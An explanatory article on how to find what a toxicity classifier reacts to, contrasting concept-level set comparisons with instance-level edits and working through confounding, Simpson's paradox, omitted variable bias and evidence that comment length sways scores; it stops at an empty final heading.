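# Finding what a text model reacts to with concept-level and instance-level tests

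## What do concept-level and instance-level tests compare?

A text classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a numerical score, usually between 0 and 1. Websites use classifiers to moderate comments, with the score representing something like the probability that a comment breaks the rules. The operator picks a threshold, say 0.7, and the software hides comments that score above it or queues them for a human moderator.

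People who run or study such a system often want to know what in a text affects its score. Suppose comments attacking immigrants score 0.2 higher on average than comments attacking women. The two groups of comments differ in their target, but probably also in vocabulary and in how openly hostile they are, so researchers can't tell from the averages alone which of these differences affected the scores. They can investigate with two basic kinds of test. A concept-level test compares the scores of two separate collections of real texts, each representing one concept. In an instance-level test, researchers make the same edit to every text in a single collection and compare each text's score before and after.

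The best-known moderation classifier is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Its last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the API, and one of its criticisms concerns what the score means. Jigsaw normalised the score against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that 80% of readers would object or measure how severe the comment is. In many studies, researchers then chose their own threshold for turning the score into a yes or no.

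Tests of what a classifier reacts to mostly compare its scores, because yes-or-no decisions don't show how much the scores changed. With a threshold of 0.7, a change from 0.65 to 0.75 flips the decision, but a much larger change from 0.1 to 0.6 does not. A difference in scores, either between two sets of texts or between a text and its edited version, is called a behaviour shift.

### Why accuracy does not answer the question

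Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled texts kept out of training. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) give two reasons to distrust this measure. Test texts usually contain the same biases as the training texts, so a model that relies on those biases can still score well. A single average also does not show which kinds of text the model gets wrong. One model they examined, a version of the language model RoBERTa fine-tuned to tell positive from negative opinions, had 94.8% accuracy on its test set but gave the wrong answer 54.8% of the time on short texts such as "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No."

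In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) give the example of a research centre that trains a classifier to detect a diagnosis from doctors' notes from several hospitals. One hospital sees the condition more often than the others and also opens its notes with its own boilerplate text, so the classifier can do well by giving weight to formatting. Testing it on more notes from the same hospitals would not reveal this shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. Accuracy drops on notes from hospitals that were not in the training data.

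In moderation, the equivalent shortcut can be to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues recount that Jigsaw found in its own early evaluations that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic just because they named an identity. Outside researchers could measure these disparities in Perspective but could not trace them to a source, because Jigsaw had documented too little about its training data and annotators.

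### How Kaleidoscope builds an example set

The terms "concept-level" and "instance-level" come from *Kaleidoscope*, a paper by Suresh, Shanmugam and colleagues for the 2023 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. It describes a testing tool of the same name for people such as the moderators of a Reddit forum (a subreddit), who must decide whether a ready-made classifier suits their rules. Some subreddits have rules that most don't, such as bans on diet advice or talk about guns, so no general benchmark will contain the right categories. For each subreddit, the researchers collected 10,000 comments that were still up and 5,000 that a moderator had removed.

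The user first turns a concept into an example set, a collection of comments that represents it. In the paper's example, the concept is insults against moderators on the subreddit r/news. The user searches for "mods", and the software sorts the matching comments into three clusters, which are roughly long rants and discussions, anti-Islamic insults, and short hostile remarks. The user keeps comments from the last two clusters as seeds.

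Similarity search then enlarges the set. A public language model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, converts every comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that places comments with related meanings close together. Kaleidoscope averages the embeddings of the seeds and retrieves the comments nearest to that average in Euclidean distance. It also clusters these comments, and the user adds whole clusters or single comments to the seeds. Kaleidoscope then recomputes the average and searches again. The user thus finds complaints about censorship and deleted posts that a search for "mods" would have missed.

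After four or five rounds, the new results start to look repetitive, and the user stops with 187 comments. But if the data contain few comments of the kind the user wants, the search drifts to comments that are not similar in the relevant way.

The user defines the finished set by choosing what goes into it, without writing a rule. This is useful because few people could write a rule for "insulting the moderators", but the set can also take on properties nobody meant to include. In the r/news walkthrough, the user focuses on short, aggressive insults and leaves out longer discussions, so the set represents short comments as well as insults to moderators.

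### The types of test and their formulas

With example sets in hand, the user specifies how the classifier ought to behave. Suresh and colleagues sort the possible specifications along two axes. Behaviour type is the kind of result the user wants: a particular output, no change (invariance), or a change in a particular direction. Granularity applies to the last two and settles whether the comparison runs between two sets or between each text and its edited version. Their examples from moderation look like this:

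| Behaviour type | Granularity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | (one set, no comparison) | The classifier should flag xenophobic attacks for removal. |
| Invariance | Concept-level | Xenophobic attacks and sexist attacks should get similar scores. |
| Invariance | Instance-level | Adding "lol" to each xenophobic attack should leave its score about the same. |
| Directional change | Concept-level | Xenophobic attacks should score higher than civil discussion. |
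| Directional change | Instance-level | Replacing "you" with "you prick" in civil discussion should raise the score. |

An output test only counts. On the 187 insults against moderators, the classifier flagged 34.2%.

For the other tests, write $f(x)$ for the score of text $x$, and $|A|$ for the number of texts in example set $A$. The concept-level shift between sets $A$ and $B$ is the difference of two averages:

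$$\Delta_{\text{concept}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} f(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} f(x)$$

The instance-level shift involves one set and an edit $T$, which turns each text $x$ into a changed text $T(x)$:

$$\Delta_{\text{instance}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} \bigl[\, f(x) - f(T(x)) \,\bigr]$$

The second formula subtracts the new score from the old one, so an edit that raises scores produces a negative shift.

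An invariance test passes if the shift stays within a tolerance $e$ that the user sets, $|\Delta| < e$. A directional test passes if the shift is larger than $e$ in the expected direction. (Suresh (2023), in *Context and Participation in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on Kaleidoscope, writes the invariance condition without the absolute value. Read literally, that would let any large negative shift pass, which can hardly be the intention.)

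Kaleidoscope also checks whether a shift could be due to chance in which comments landed in the sets. According to Suresh, it uses an unpaired t-test for concept-level shifts and a paired one for instance-level shifts. The tests differ because every edited comment has its own original, whereas comments in $A$ have no partners in $B$. Suppose an edit lowers the scores of three comments from 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Each comment's score drops by 0.1. Someone who treated the six scores as two unrelated groups would reasonably attribute the 0.1 difference between the groups to chance, because scores within each group differ by up to 0.6.

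Statistical significance is a better guide for directional tests than for invariance tests. If a t-test on two sets of a hundred comments each finds no significant difference, the sets may be too small to reveal a true difference larger than the user would tolerate. Averages can also hide changes in individual scores. If an edit raises half the scores by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2, the mean doesn't change, so Kaleidoscope plots a histogram of the individual before-and-after differences next to the mean.

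Both kinds of test can often address the same question. To find out whether a classifier treats anti-Semitic and anti-Asian comments alike, a user can collect a set of each and compare the averages, or take only the anti-Semitic set and replace "Jewish" with "Asian" in every comment. Comparing two sets uses comments that people really wrote, but the sets may also differ in other ways, such as length. Replacing the word keeps the rest of each comment the same, but may produce sentences that nobody would write.

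### What earlier tools offered

Most testing tools before Kaleidoscope worked at the instance level. CheckList (Ribeiro and colleagues) generates test sentences from fill-in templates and applies edits such as typos or swapped place names to existing texts. Errudite (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) provides a query language for grouping texts by linguistic features and rules for rewriting a whole group at once. Robustness Gym (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) combines subgroups, edits, adversarial attacks and ready-made evaluation sets in one toolkit.

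The way a tool collects its texts can change the result considerably. Suresh and colleagues used three tools to test whether a classifier flags political comments, which the subreddit r/funny forbids. With CheckList, they generated 30,600 sentences from one family of templates and 8,800 from another, and the classifier missed 99% of the first set and 86% of the second. An Errudite filter for the names of political figures found 124 real comments, and the classifier missed 80% of them. It missed 66% of the 272 comments in the Kaleidoscope set. The researchers suggest that political comments on r/funny tend to be aggressive or insulting, which would make them easier to catch than bland template sentences. This explanation is plausible, but the four percentages alone cannot confirm it.

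Errudite had already shown how grouping examples and editing them can lead to different conclusions. Wu and colleagues studied a model that answers questions by picking words out of a passage. Asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, it chose John Debney, whom the passage credits with a 1996 arrangement, over Murray Gold. They suspected that a distractor, a second name of the same type, misled the model. To test this, they gathered all 192 errors that fit the pattern and replaced the wrongly chosen words with a "#" sign. Although every passage contained a distractor, removing the one the model had chosen corrected only 48% of the errors. In 23% of the cases, the model still picked the same spot, which now held a meaningless symbol, so something other than the distractor must have caused those errors. In the remaining 29%, it moved to a different wrong answer, nearly always another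 distractor.

### Confounds, counterfactual pairs and causal effects

The distractor study depends on the difference between a property that accompanies a result and one that causes it. Three terms from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with causes, make this difference easier to discuss.

A confound is a property that differs between the compared texts along with the property under study and may also affect the score. Feder and colleagues give the example of a forum where posts with a female profile icon receive fewer likes. The icon may be the cause, but users with that icon may also write more often about topics that the forum's wider audience seldom likes. Topic would then be a confound, and the raw difference in likes would combine its effect with the icon's.

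A counterfactual pair consists of two texts that differ only in the property under study. In the hospital illustration, the pair would be a doctor's note in one hospital's style and the note a doctor at the other hospital would have written for the same patient and diagnosis.

The causal effect of a property is the average change in the model's score when that property changes and the rest of the text stays the same. If $x_1$ is a text with the property, $x_0$ is the same text without it, and $f$ gives the model's score, the effect is the average of $f(x_1) - f(x_0)$ over all such pairs. Suppose a thousand notes score 0.05 higher on average with the boilerplate than without it, and nothing else about them differs. The causal effect of the boilerplate is then 0.05 for notes of that kind, but it could be larger or smaller for other kinds.

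Scientists usually can't measure such differences directly, because they can't observe the same post at the same moment with both a female icon and a male one. Feder and colleagues cite this as the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers can still estimate the average effect, for instance by randomly assigning each post an icon and comparing the two groups, but they can't measure the effect on any single post. A classifier's score is an unusually easy case, since anyone with access to the classifier can submit both versions of a text. The difficult part is writing the second version. An instance-level shift equals the causal effect (with the sign reversed if the edit adds the property) only when the edit changes the property and nothing else that affects the score. Anything else the edit changes is an off-target change. Even adding "lol" makes a comment both less formal and slightly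 longer.

Perspective's shutdown will limit which new tests researchers can run on it. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets so that research on it can continue. Anyone will be able to run new concept-level comparisons on that archive. A new instance-level test requires a score for the edited text, so from January 2027 researchers will be able to run one only where the archive already contains both versions.

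## Why can a comparison of two sets not name the cause?

Comparing anti-Semitic with anti-Asian comments shows the weakness of concept-level tests. Suresh and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the anti-Semitic comments in the data are usually much shorter and the classifier flags them more often. The classifier may be reacting to their content or to their length, and the difference between the averages doesn't show which.

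In an invented example, set A contains 100 anti-Semitic comments, 80 short and 20 long, and set B contains 100 anti-Asian comments, 20 short and 80 long. A length-only model gives every short comment a score of 0.7 and every long comment 0.3, so its average is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 on A and 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38 on B. A content-only model gives every anti-Semitic comment 0.62 and every anti-Asian comment 0.38. A concept-level test returns the same shift, 0.24, for both models, although only the content-only model treats attacks on the two groups differently.

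A mixed model reacts to both the length of a comment and the group it targets. It scores short comments higher than long ones, and at each length it scores anti-Asian comments 0.10 higher than anti-Semitic ones.

| Invented model | A, short | A, long | B, short | B, long | Average of A | Average of B | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-only | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
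| Content-only | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Mixed | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

For the mixed model, the shift has the wrong sign. Set A averages 0.14 more than set B, so the model seems to score anti-Semitic comments higher, but at each length it scores anti-Asian comments 0.10 higher. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. If the gap at each length were 0.24 instead, set B would score 0.94 and 0.54 and average 0.62, the same as set A. The model would then pass an invariance test with a shift of zero, despite the 0.24 gap between the two groups at each length.

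Comparing comments of similar length would distinguish these models, but only because length is the one other difference between the two sets and the user has recorded it.

Trained networks can behave like the length-only model. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one version of the data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Because the researchers generated the images, they could recolour each bar and leave the rest of the image alone. The prediction did not change, so colour had no effect on this network. Yet TCAV, an established explanation method based on correlations, gave colour an importance score of 1.0. Comparing the network's average output on green and red images would also make colour look important.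 Suppose there are equally many bars of each orientation, and the network always answers correctly, with 0 for horizontal and 1 for vertical. The green images would then average 0.9 and the red ones 0.1.

### The bias formula

A simple formula gives the size of the error when the score is linear, meaning that each property adds a fixed amount. Let $c(x)$ be 1 for a comment in set A and 0 for a comment in set B, and let $\ell(x)$ be the comment's length. The score is then

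$$f(x) = \alpha + \beta\, c(x) + \gamma\, \ell(x)$$

Here $\beta$ is the causal effect of the content, $\gamma$ is the effect of one unit of length, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Writing $\bar\ell_A$ and $\bar\ell_B$ for the mean lengths, the average score is $\alpha + \beta + \gamma\bar\ell_A$ on set A and $\alpha + \gamma\bar\ell_B$ on set B. Subtracting the second average from the first gives

$$\Delta_{\text{concept}} = \beta + \gamma\,(\bar\ell_A - \bar\ell_B)$$

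The observed shift is therefore the effect of the content plus the effect of length times the difference in mean length. In the invented example, a short comment counts as 0 and a long one as 1, so the mean length is the share of long comments. This is 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B, a difference of −0.6. For the length-only model, $\beta$ is 0 and $\gamma$ is −0.4, so the shift is 0 + (−0.4)(−0.6) = 0.24. For the mixed model, the shift is −0.10 + 0.24 = 0.14.

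The user can measure the shift and the difference in length, but these give only one equation for the two unknowns, so for any value of $\beta$, some value of $\gamma$ fits the measurements.

Statisticians call the extra term omitted variable bias. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) summarise it in *Making sense of sensitivity* as the confounder's "impact times its imbalance". The impact is how much the outcome differs with the confounder, and the imbalance is how much the compared groups differ in it. If either is zero, so is the bias. Length, for example, adds no bias if the model ignores it or, with a linear score, if both sets have the same mean length.

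The product also shows how strong a confound must be to explain a result away. Cinelli and Hazlett use a study from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages scored about 0.10 higher on an index of favourable attitudes to peace that runs from 0 to 1. A sceptic might object that the injured lived more often in the centre of the village, where attitudes may have differed anyway. If they did so 25 percentage points more often, living in the centre would have to raise the index by about 0.4 to account for the whole difference, which is hard to believe of small, fairly uniform villages. The same reasoning applies to the comments. A user who knew that length changes the score by at most 0.1 could attribute at most 0.06 of the 0.24 shift to length, but they could not learn that limit from the two averages.

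### More comments and smaller p-values

A larger sample looks like the obvious remedy, but it reduces only the error that comes from the luck of the draw. For the length-only model, the scores within each set have a standard deviation of 0.16. With $n$ comments in each set, the standard error of the shift, its typical chance variation from sample to sample, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16^2}{n} + \frac{0.16^2}{n}}$$

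With 100 comments per set, the standard error is about 0.023, and the 95% confidence interval for the shift runs from 0.20 to 0.28. With 10,000 comments per set and the same mix of lengths, the interval narrows to between 0.236 and 0.244. The causal effect of content in this model is zero, so the larger study only estimates more precisely a shift that content did not cause.

A significant p-value does not rule out confounding either. In the example, the two kinds of comment do have different average scores. The shift is more than ten standard errors from zero with 100 comments per set and more than a hundred with 10,000. Kaleidoscope's t-test correctly rules out chance, but it does not test whether the shift comes from content or length. Cinelli and Hazlett make the same point about regression, where sample size has no bearing on how robust an estimate is to confounding.

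In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with samples of equal size. They mainly study reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. They call the difference between two averages the naive estimator and point out that it would not isolate one property even with unlimited data. For one experiment, they used an existing classifier that judges whether film reviews are positive and drew several samples of 9,374 reviews each. They increased the share of positive reviews among the long ones from sample to sample. The difference in score between long and short reviews changed strongly with the mix of reviews, although the classifier stayed the same. The researchers expected the true effect of length to be close to zero. Even if that guess is somewhat off, the true effect could not depend on which reviews they sampled.

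### Confounds nobody measured

Length is an easy confound to deal with, since a computer can count words. Two sets of hostile comments may also differ in tone, typos, topic and dialect. With a linear score, each of these properties contributes its own term to the shift. If $z_k$ is the $k$-th property and $\gamma_k$ its effect,

$$\Delta_{\text{concept}} = \beta + \sum_k \gamma_k\,(\bar z_{k,A} - \bar z_{k,B})$$

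The terms can have opposite signs, so removing one confound does not necessarily bring the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose that content adds 0.10, length adds 0.24 and tone subtracts 0.20. The raw shift is 0.14, close to the true content effect of 0.10. Correcting for length alone gives −0.10, which has the wrong sign.

Another experiment by Reber and colleagues shows how an unrecorded property can mislead. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then scored all the reviews with a reward model. There is no reason for a review's first letter to affect its score, but numerous typos do lower it. Comparing the averages therefore made it look as if the model penalised an opening vowel, and the apparent penalty grew with the share of misspelled words. Someone who had recorded only first letters and scores could not have discovered that the typos were the cause.

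In ordinary text, the correlations are everywhere, though nobody inserts them on purpose. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, describe language as "highly aliased", meaning that its properties are correlated. For example, humour in film scripts tends to come with positive emotion and optimism. A user can't solve the problem by listing every other property, because a full description of a text would need an almost unlimited number of variables. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, find that naive estimates of a text property's effect are substantially biased, because the same words convey both the property and everything else about the text.

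Random assignment, the usual answer to unmeasured confounds, makes groups of readers comparable but does not remove other differences between the texts they read. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, consider studies in which researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, such as a campaign advertisement with or without an attack on the opponent. If the attack advertisement is also more ominous, readers may be reacting to that instead. Of 29 survey experiments with texts in two leading political science journals, they judged 66% open to this problem. A classifier test has the same problem with its texts, even though it rules out differences between readers by using the same model for every comment.

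Even if the user could rule out length, "content" would still cover several possible causes: the slurs in the comments, the events they mention and the stereotypes they repeat. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) discusses a similar problem with a classifier that judges the sentiment of news articles. Its predictions might correlate strongly with mentions of a politician such as Donald Trump, which would suggest political bias. But articles about him may also contain harsher adjectives, and a classifier that reacts only to adjectives would show the same correlation without being politically biased. The politician's name is also hard to separate from the rest of the article, which would probably still reveal whom it was about if the name were deleted. The paper adds that it isn't clear which concepts should be treated as having produced a text, so any list of possible causes depends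 on the researcher's assumptions about how people write.

### When properties interact

All the calculations so far assume that content adds the same amount to the score at every length. If it doesn't, there may be no single answer to how much of a shift is due to content, even with complete knowledge of the model.

Another invented model gives a high score only to comments that are both short and anti-Semitic. This might be because the group's name affects the score more in a comment of eight words than in one of eighty, and because the model has learned to treat only one of the two names as a warning sign.

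| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Semitic | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Anti-Asian | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With the same mix of lengths as before, set A averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70 and set B averages 0.30, a shift of 0.40. To divide this shift between content and length, we can turn set A into set B in two steps. If we change the content first, the average falls from 0.70 to 0.30 and changing the lengths afterwards has no effect, so content seems to account for all 0.40. If we change the lengths first, the average falls from 0.70 to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40, and changing the content then lowers it to 0.30. In this order, length accounts for 0.30 of the shift and content for only 0.10.

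Both calculations are correct. Content has an effect of 0.5 in short comments and none in long ones, so its average effect depends on the share of short comments. Lin and colleagues account for this dependence by defining an isolated causal effect as the effect of one property averaged over a stated distribution of the rest of the text. Two distributions they recommend are that of the whole collection and that of only the texts with the property. The whole collection is half short and half long, so the effect is 0.25, while the mix of lengths in the anti-Semitic comments gives 0.40. A researcher who reports either number as "the effect of content" has to say which texts it applies to.

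Fong and Grimmer find a related gap in survey experiments, 97% of which used a single text for each condition. The results hold for those texts, and extending them to others requires assuming that the property being tested does not interact with the rest of the wording. There is good reason to doubt this. For example, "not" makes "good" negative and "bad" positive, so its average effect over equal numbers of both could be close to zero even if a classifier reacts strongly to it every time. Reber and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Joshi, Pan and He, which found that many features that correlate with a text's label affect classifiers in combination with other features.

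The invented model raises the score only when a comment is both short and anti-Semitic. A concept-level test can't reveal this either. It returns 0.70 and 0.30, as it would for a model that ignored length and gave every anti-Semitic comment 0.70 and every anti-Asian comment 0.30.

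## Do classifiers of abusive text really react to length?

The last section used an invented model that reacts only to length, but developers of toxicity classifiers have long suspected that length affects real scores too. For that to happen, toxic and harmless comments must differ in length in the training data, and the trained model must use the difference. The evidence that they differ in length is good, but the evidence that models use this difference is more limited and mostly indirect.

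### Jigsaw's length bands

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) describe some of Jigsaw's early toxicity classifiers in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They trained convolutional neural networks, which look for patterns in short runs of neighbouring words, on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment toxic or non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and the networks learned to treat it as a sign of toxicity. Toxic comments also tended to be shorter, and the researchers call their networks "sensitive to length".

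To weaken the link between identity words and toxicity, the researchers added harmless texts containing those words. For each word, they added enough texts in each band of comment length to bring the share of toxic texts into line with the whole dataset. Suppose "gay" appears in 100 short comments, 60 of them toxic. Adding 500 long, harmless texts with the word would lower the toxic share to 60 in 600, or 10%, which is about normal for this kind of data. But 60% of the short texts with the word would still be toxic, so a network that can distinguish short texts from long ones could still treat "gay" in a short comment as a sign of toxicity.

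The researchers took the 4,620 new texts from Wikipedia articles. They assumed that published articles are harmless, and when they checked 1,000 texts, 99.5% were. They also trained a control network with 4,620 randomly chosen texts from Wikipedia articles, so they could tell whether any improvement came simply from having more data or from the calmer prose of an encyclopedia. They trained each kind of network ten times, then tested it on ordinary comments and on 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic, with different identity words filled in.

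| Network | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, template sentences | Unevenness of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 |
| Random texts added | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 |
| Balanced texts added | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The last column sums the gaps between each identity word's false-alarm rate and the overall rate. The balanced texts reduced this total by 29%, while the random texts slightly increased it, so the improvement depended on which texts the researchers added.

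The results don't show how much the length bands contributed. The balanced texts, unlike the random ones, contained identity words and had matched lengths, and the researchers didn't train a network on texts with the words balanced but the lengths unmatched. They also don't report how much length changes a score.

*Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that early users of the Perspective API complained it was more likely to rate shorter inputs as toxic. The API may have been reacting to length, but short comments may also be hostile more often.

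### A classifier trained to ignore identity

In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) tried to train a toxicity classifier that doesn't rely on mentions of a group. They concluded that the classifier had probably learned to use comment length instead.

Their data came from Civil Comments, a collection of about 2 million comments on news articles. Around 450,000 of these have labels for the groups they discuss. The researchers ran the experiment separately for comments about Black people, Muslims, LGBTQ people and neurodiverse people. Each time, they built three sets of comments, which they call environments. In every environment, half the comments were toxic and half were about the group, but the link between the two varied:

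| Environment | Toxic share of comments about the group | Toxic share of the other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Training 2 | 90% | 10% |
| Test | 10% | 90% |

A classifier that relied only on whether a comment was about the group would be right on 85% of the training comments but only 10% of the test comments. Ordinary training minimises the total error on the training data, so it favours this shortcut.

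The alternative they tried, invariant risk minimisation, looks for a way of scoring comments that works best in all the training environments at once. Identity doesn't meet this standard. If a model's raw score is the logarithm of the odds that a comment is toxic, the best score for a comment about the group is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ in the first environment and $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ in the second. No single value is best in both, so a model that relies on identity has to compromise, and the method penalises the compromise. In its practical version, it minimises

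$$\sum_{e} \Bigl[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\bigl\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \bigr\|^2 \Bigr]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the function that gives each comment its raw score, $R^e$ is the average error in training environment $e$, and $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1. The second term measures how quickly scaling all the scores slightly up or down would change the error. It is zero when the scores already have the best scale for that environment, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

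The method helped somewhat. In the test environment, accuracy rose from 48.2% with ordinary training to 58.1% for comments about Black people, and from 48.6% to 57.0% for comments about Muslims. It rose less for comments about LGBTQ people and did not improve for comments about neurodiverse people. The researchers estimated that a model unaffected by identity would reach about 80%.

To find out what the invariant model was using, they represented the comments in a simpler way. FastText, a published set of word embeddings, assigns each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. The researchers turned each comment into one list by either adding up its word embeddings or averaging them. The sum is the average multiplied by the number of words, so the two lists point in the same direction and, by the usual cosine measure of similarity, have the same meaning. However, longer comments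 tend to have larger sums, whereas averaging removes this difference. The researchers also gave the classifier an extra column containing 1 if the comment was about the group and 0 if it wasn't. Averaged over the four identities, the accuracies were:

| Word embeddings | Training method | Accuracy on training environments | Accuracy on test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | Ordinary | 84.5% | 56.5% |
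| Summed | Invariant | 80.0% | 62.3% |
| Averaged | Ordinary | 85.1% | 12.0% |
| Averaged | Invariant | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The training figures come from held-out comments from those environments. With averaged embeddings, the ordinary model behaved almost exactly like one given only identity, and the invariant model did no better than chance. Adragna and colleagues infer that summing preserved a stable clue to toxicity that averaging destroyed. They call length the "best candidate" for this clue.

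### Length or scale?

Summing the embeddings also makes the numbers much larger, which could affect the result even if length were useless. Let $m$ be the average embedding of a comment with $n$ words, and let $z$ be the identity column. The classifier, a logistic regression, learns weights $u$, $v$ and $b$. Its raw score is

$$u \cdot m + v z + b \quad \text{(averaged)} \qquad\qquad n\,(u \cdot m) + v z + b \quad \text{(summed)}$$

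The $n$ in the second formula differs between comments, so it carries information about length. It also gives the text more weight relative to the identity column, which contains only 0s and 1s in both versions.

The balance between them matters because the researchers used L2 regularisation, which penalises the squares of a model's weights. If one number in the average embedding of an invented 50-word comment is 0.02, the corresponding number in the sum is 1. To raise the raw score by 1, the classifier needs a weight of 1 on the sum but 50 on the average, and the penalty for the larger weight is 2,500 times as high. Averaging therefore lets the classifier lower its training error with a smaller penalty by using the identity column than by using the embedding. A classifier that relied on the column for this reason would also get about 85% in training and 10% in the test.

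This may not have happened. A real classifier can spread its weight over many numbers in the embedding, which lowers the penalty, and the effect also depends on how strong the regularisation was. The researchers tried strengths from 0.00001 to 0.1, a range that includes both negligible and serious effects.

The near-chance result is also suspicious. A comment full of insults has a different average embedding from a polite one, so averaged embeddings should help predict toxicity even when identity is set aside. The researchers estimated the best possible accuracy with a logistic regression on comments that mentioned none of the identities, and it was right 80.3% of the time.

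A likelier explanation is that the invariant model gave every comment the same score. If all raw scores are zero, multiplying them by $w$ changes nothing, so the penalty disappears. The researchers chose the settings with the highest combined accuracy on the training and test environments, which could have favoured this outcome. If both accuracies counted equally, random guessing would total 100 points and a model that relied on identity would total about 95. The test environment also influenced the choice of model, so the test accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

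The main experiment gives another reason for doubt. The researchers used Sentence-BERT, a language model that also averages over the words of a comment, but first adjusts each word's numbers to the surrounding text. With the identity column added, the ordinary model averaged 42% in the test environment and the invariant model 57%, so averaging over words doesn't always cause a collapse by itself.

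Multiplying every averaged embedding by the same constant, say 50, could separate the two explanations, because it would restore the scale of the sums without restoring information about each comment's length. If the accuracies stayed at 12% and 50%, scale would no longer be a plausible explanation, but if they recovered, scale alone could explain the result. The researchers could also have given the classifier the word count as a separate column. They report neither test, so length remains a reasonable guess.

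Even if the guess is right, it concerns a simple classifier trained on one collection of news comments. Adragna and colleagues stress that length doesn't cause toxicity and would probably predict it less well on Twitter, which limits the length of comments.

### What embeddings retain about length

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can preserve length even when they average over words. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show this with an error in one of Liu's own earlier studies. That study had examined whether political discussion on Reddit was becoming more uniform after the arrival of ChatGPT. For each month, it calculated the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of different comments:

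$$H = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} x_i^{\top} x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of comment $i$, scaled to length 1, and $n$ is the number of comments. The study found that after December 2022, comments by conservatives rose 0.0081 above their earlier trend, while comments by liberals changed far less.

Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With DeBERTa, the transformer from the earlier study, average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. This increase is about eight times the supposed effect of ChatGPT. Of two other models, both trained to compare sentences, BGE showed a rise in similarity from 0.452 to 0.612, while mpnet stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

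Length could also explain the apparent change after 2022. Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stayed about the same. Similarity fell as the comments got shorter and then levelled off. A straight line fitted to the years before December 2022 predicts a further fall, so the levelling off looks like a sudden rise.

To test this explanation, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from both forums and all years. The replacements reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. But short comments from 2019 might still differ in content from short comments from 2024, so the researchers also ran a simulation in which both groups drew from the same pool of 8,000 comments, each at least 200 words long. For each group and month, they drew 1,000 comments and cut each to a length picked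 at random from the real lengths for that group and month. Any systematic difference between the groups then had to come from how the comments were cut. The simulation produced a difference of 0.0069, 78% of the 0.0089 in the real sample.

Cutting a comment from its first 150 words to its first ten removes information as well as words, so the content isn't strictly "fixed". The simulation shows that the result can occur without any difference in topic, author or political opinion between the groups, but it can't show whether the model responds to the number of words itself.

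The same problem appeared in 575,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, although these texts had grown longer. On two technical sites, similarity rose by 1.62 and 1.63 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release. Random answers of the same length produced larger increases, 1.90 and 2.09. In the Reddit data, calculating similarity separately within five length bands and averaging the results reduced the difference between the political groups from 3.96 standard deviations to 1.09, which was no longer statistically significant.

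Liu and Shu did not test a toxicity classifier. Many toxicity classifiers calculate their score from a transformer's embedding, so they can often use length, but a classifier can also give it no weight. Length might also affect a concept-level test earlier, when the user collects the comments. If the embedding reflects length, a similarity search that starts from short insults could return mostly short comments. The difference between BGE and mpnet suggests this would depend heavily on the embedding model.

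### Language models as moderators

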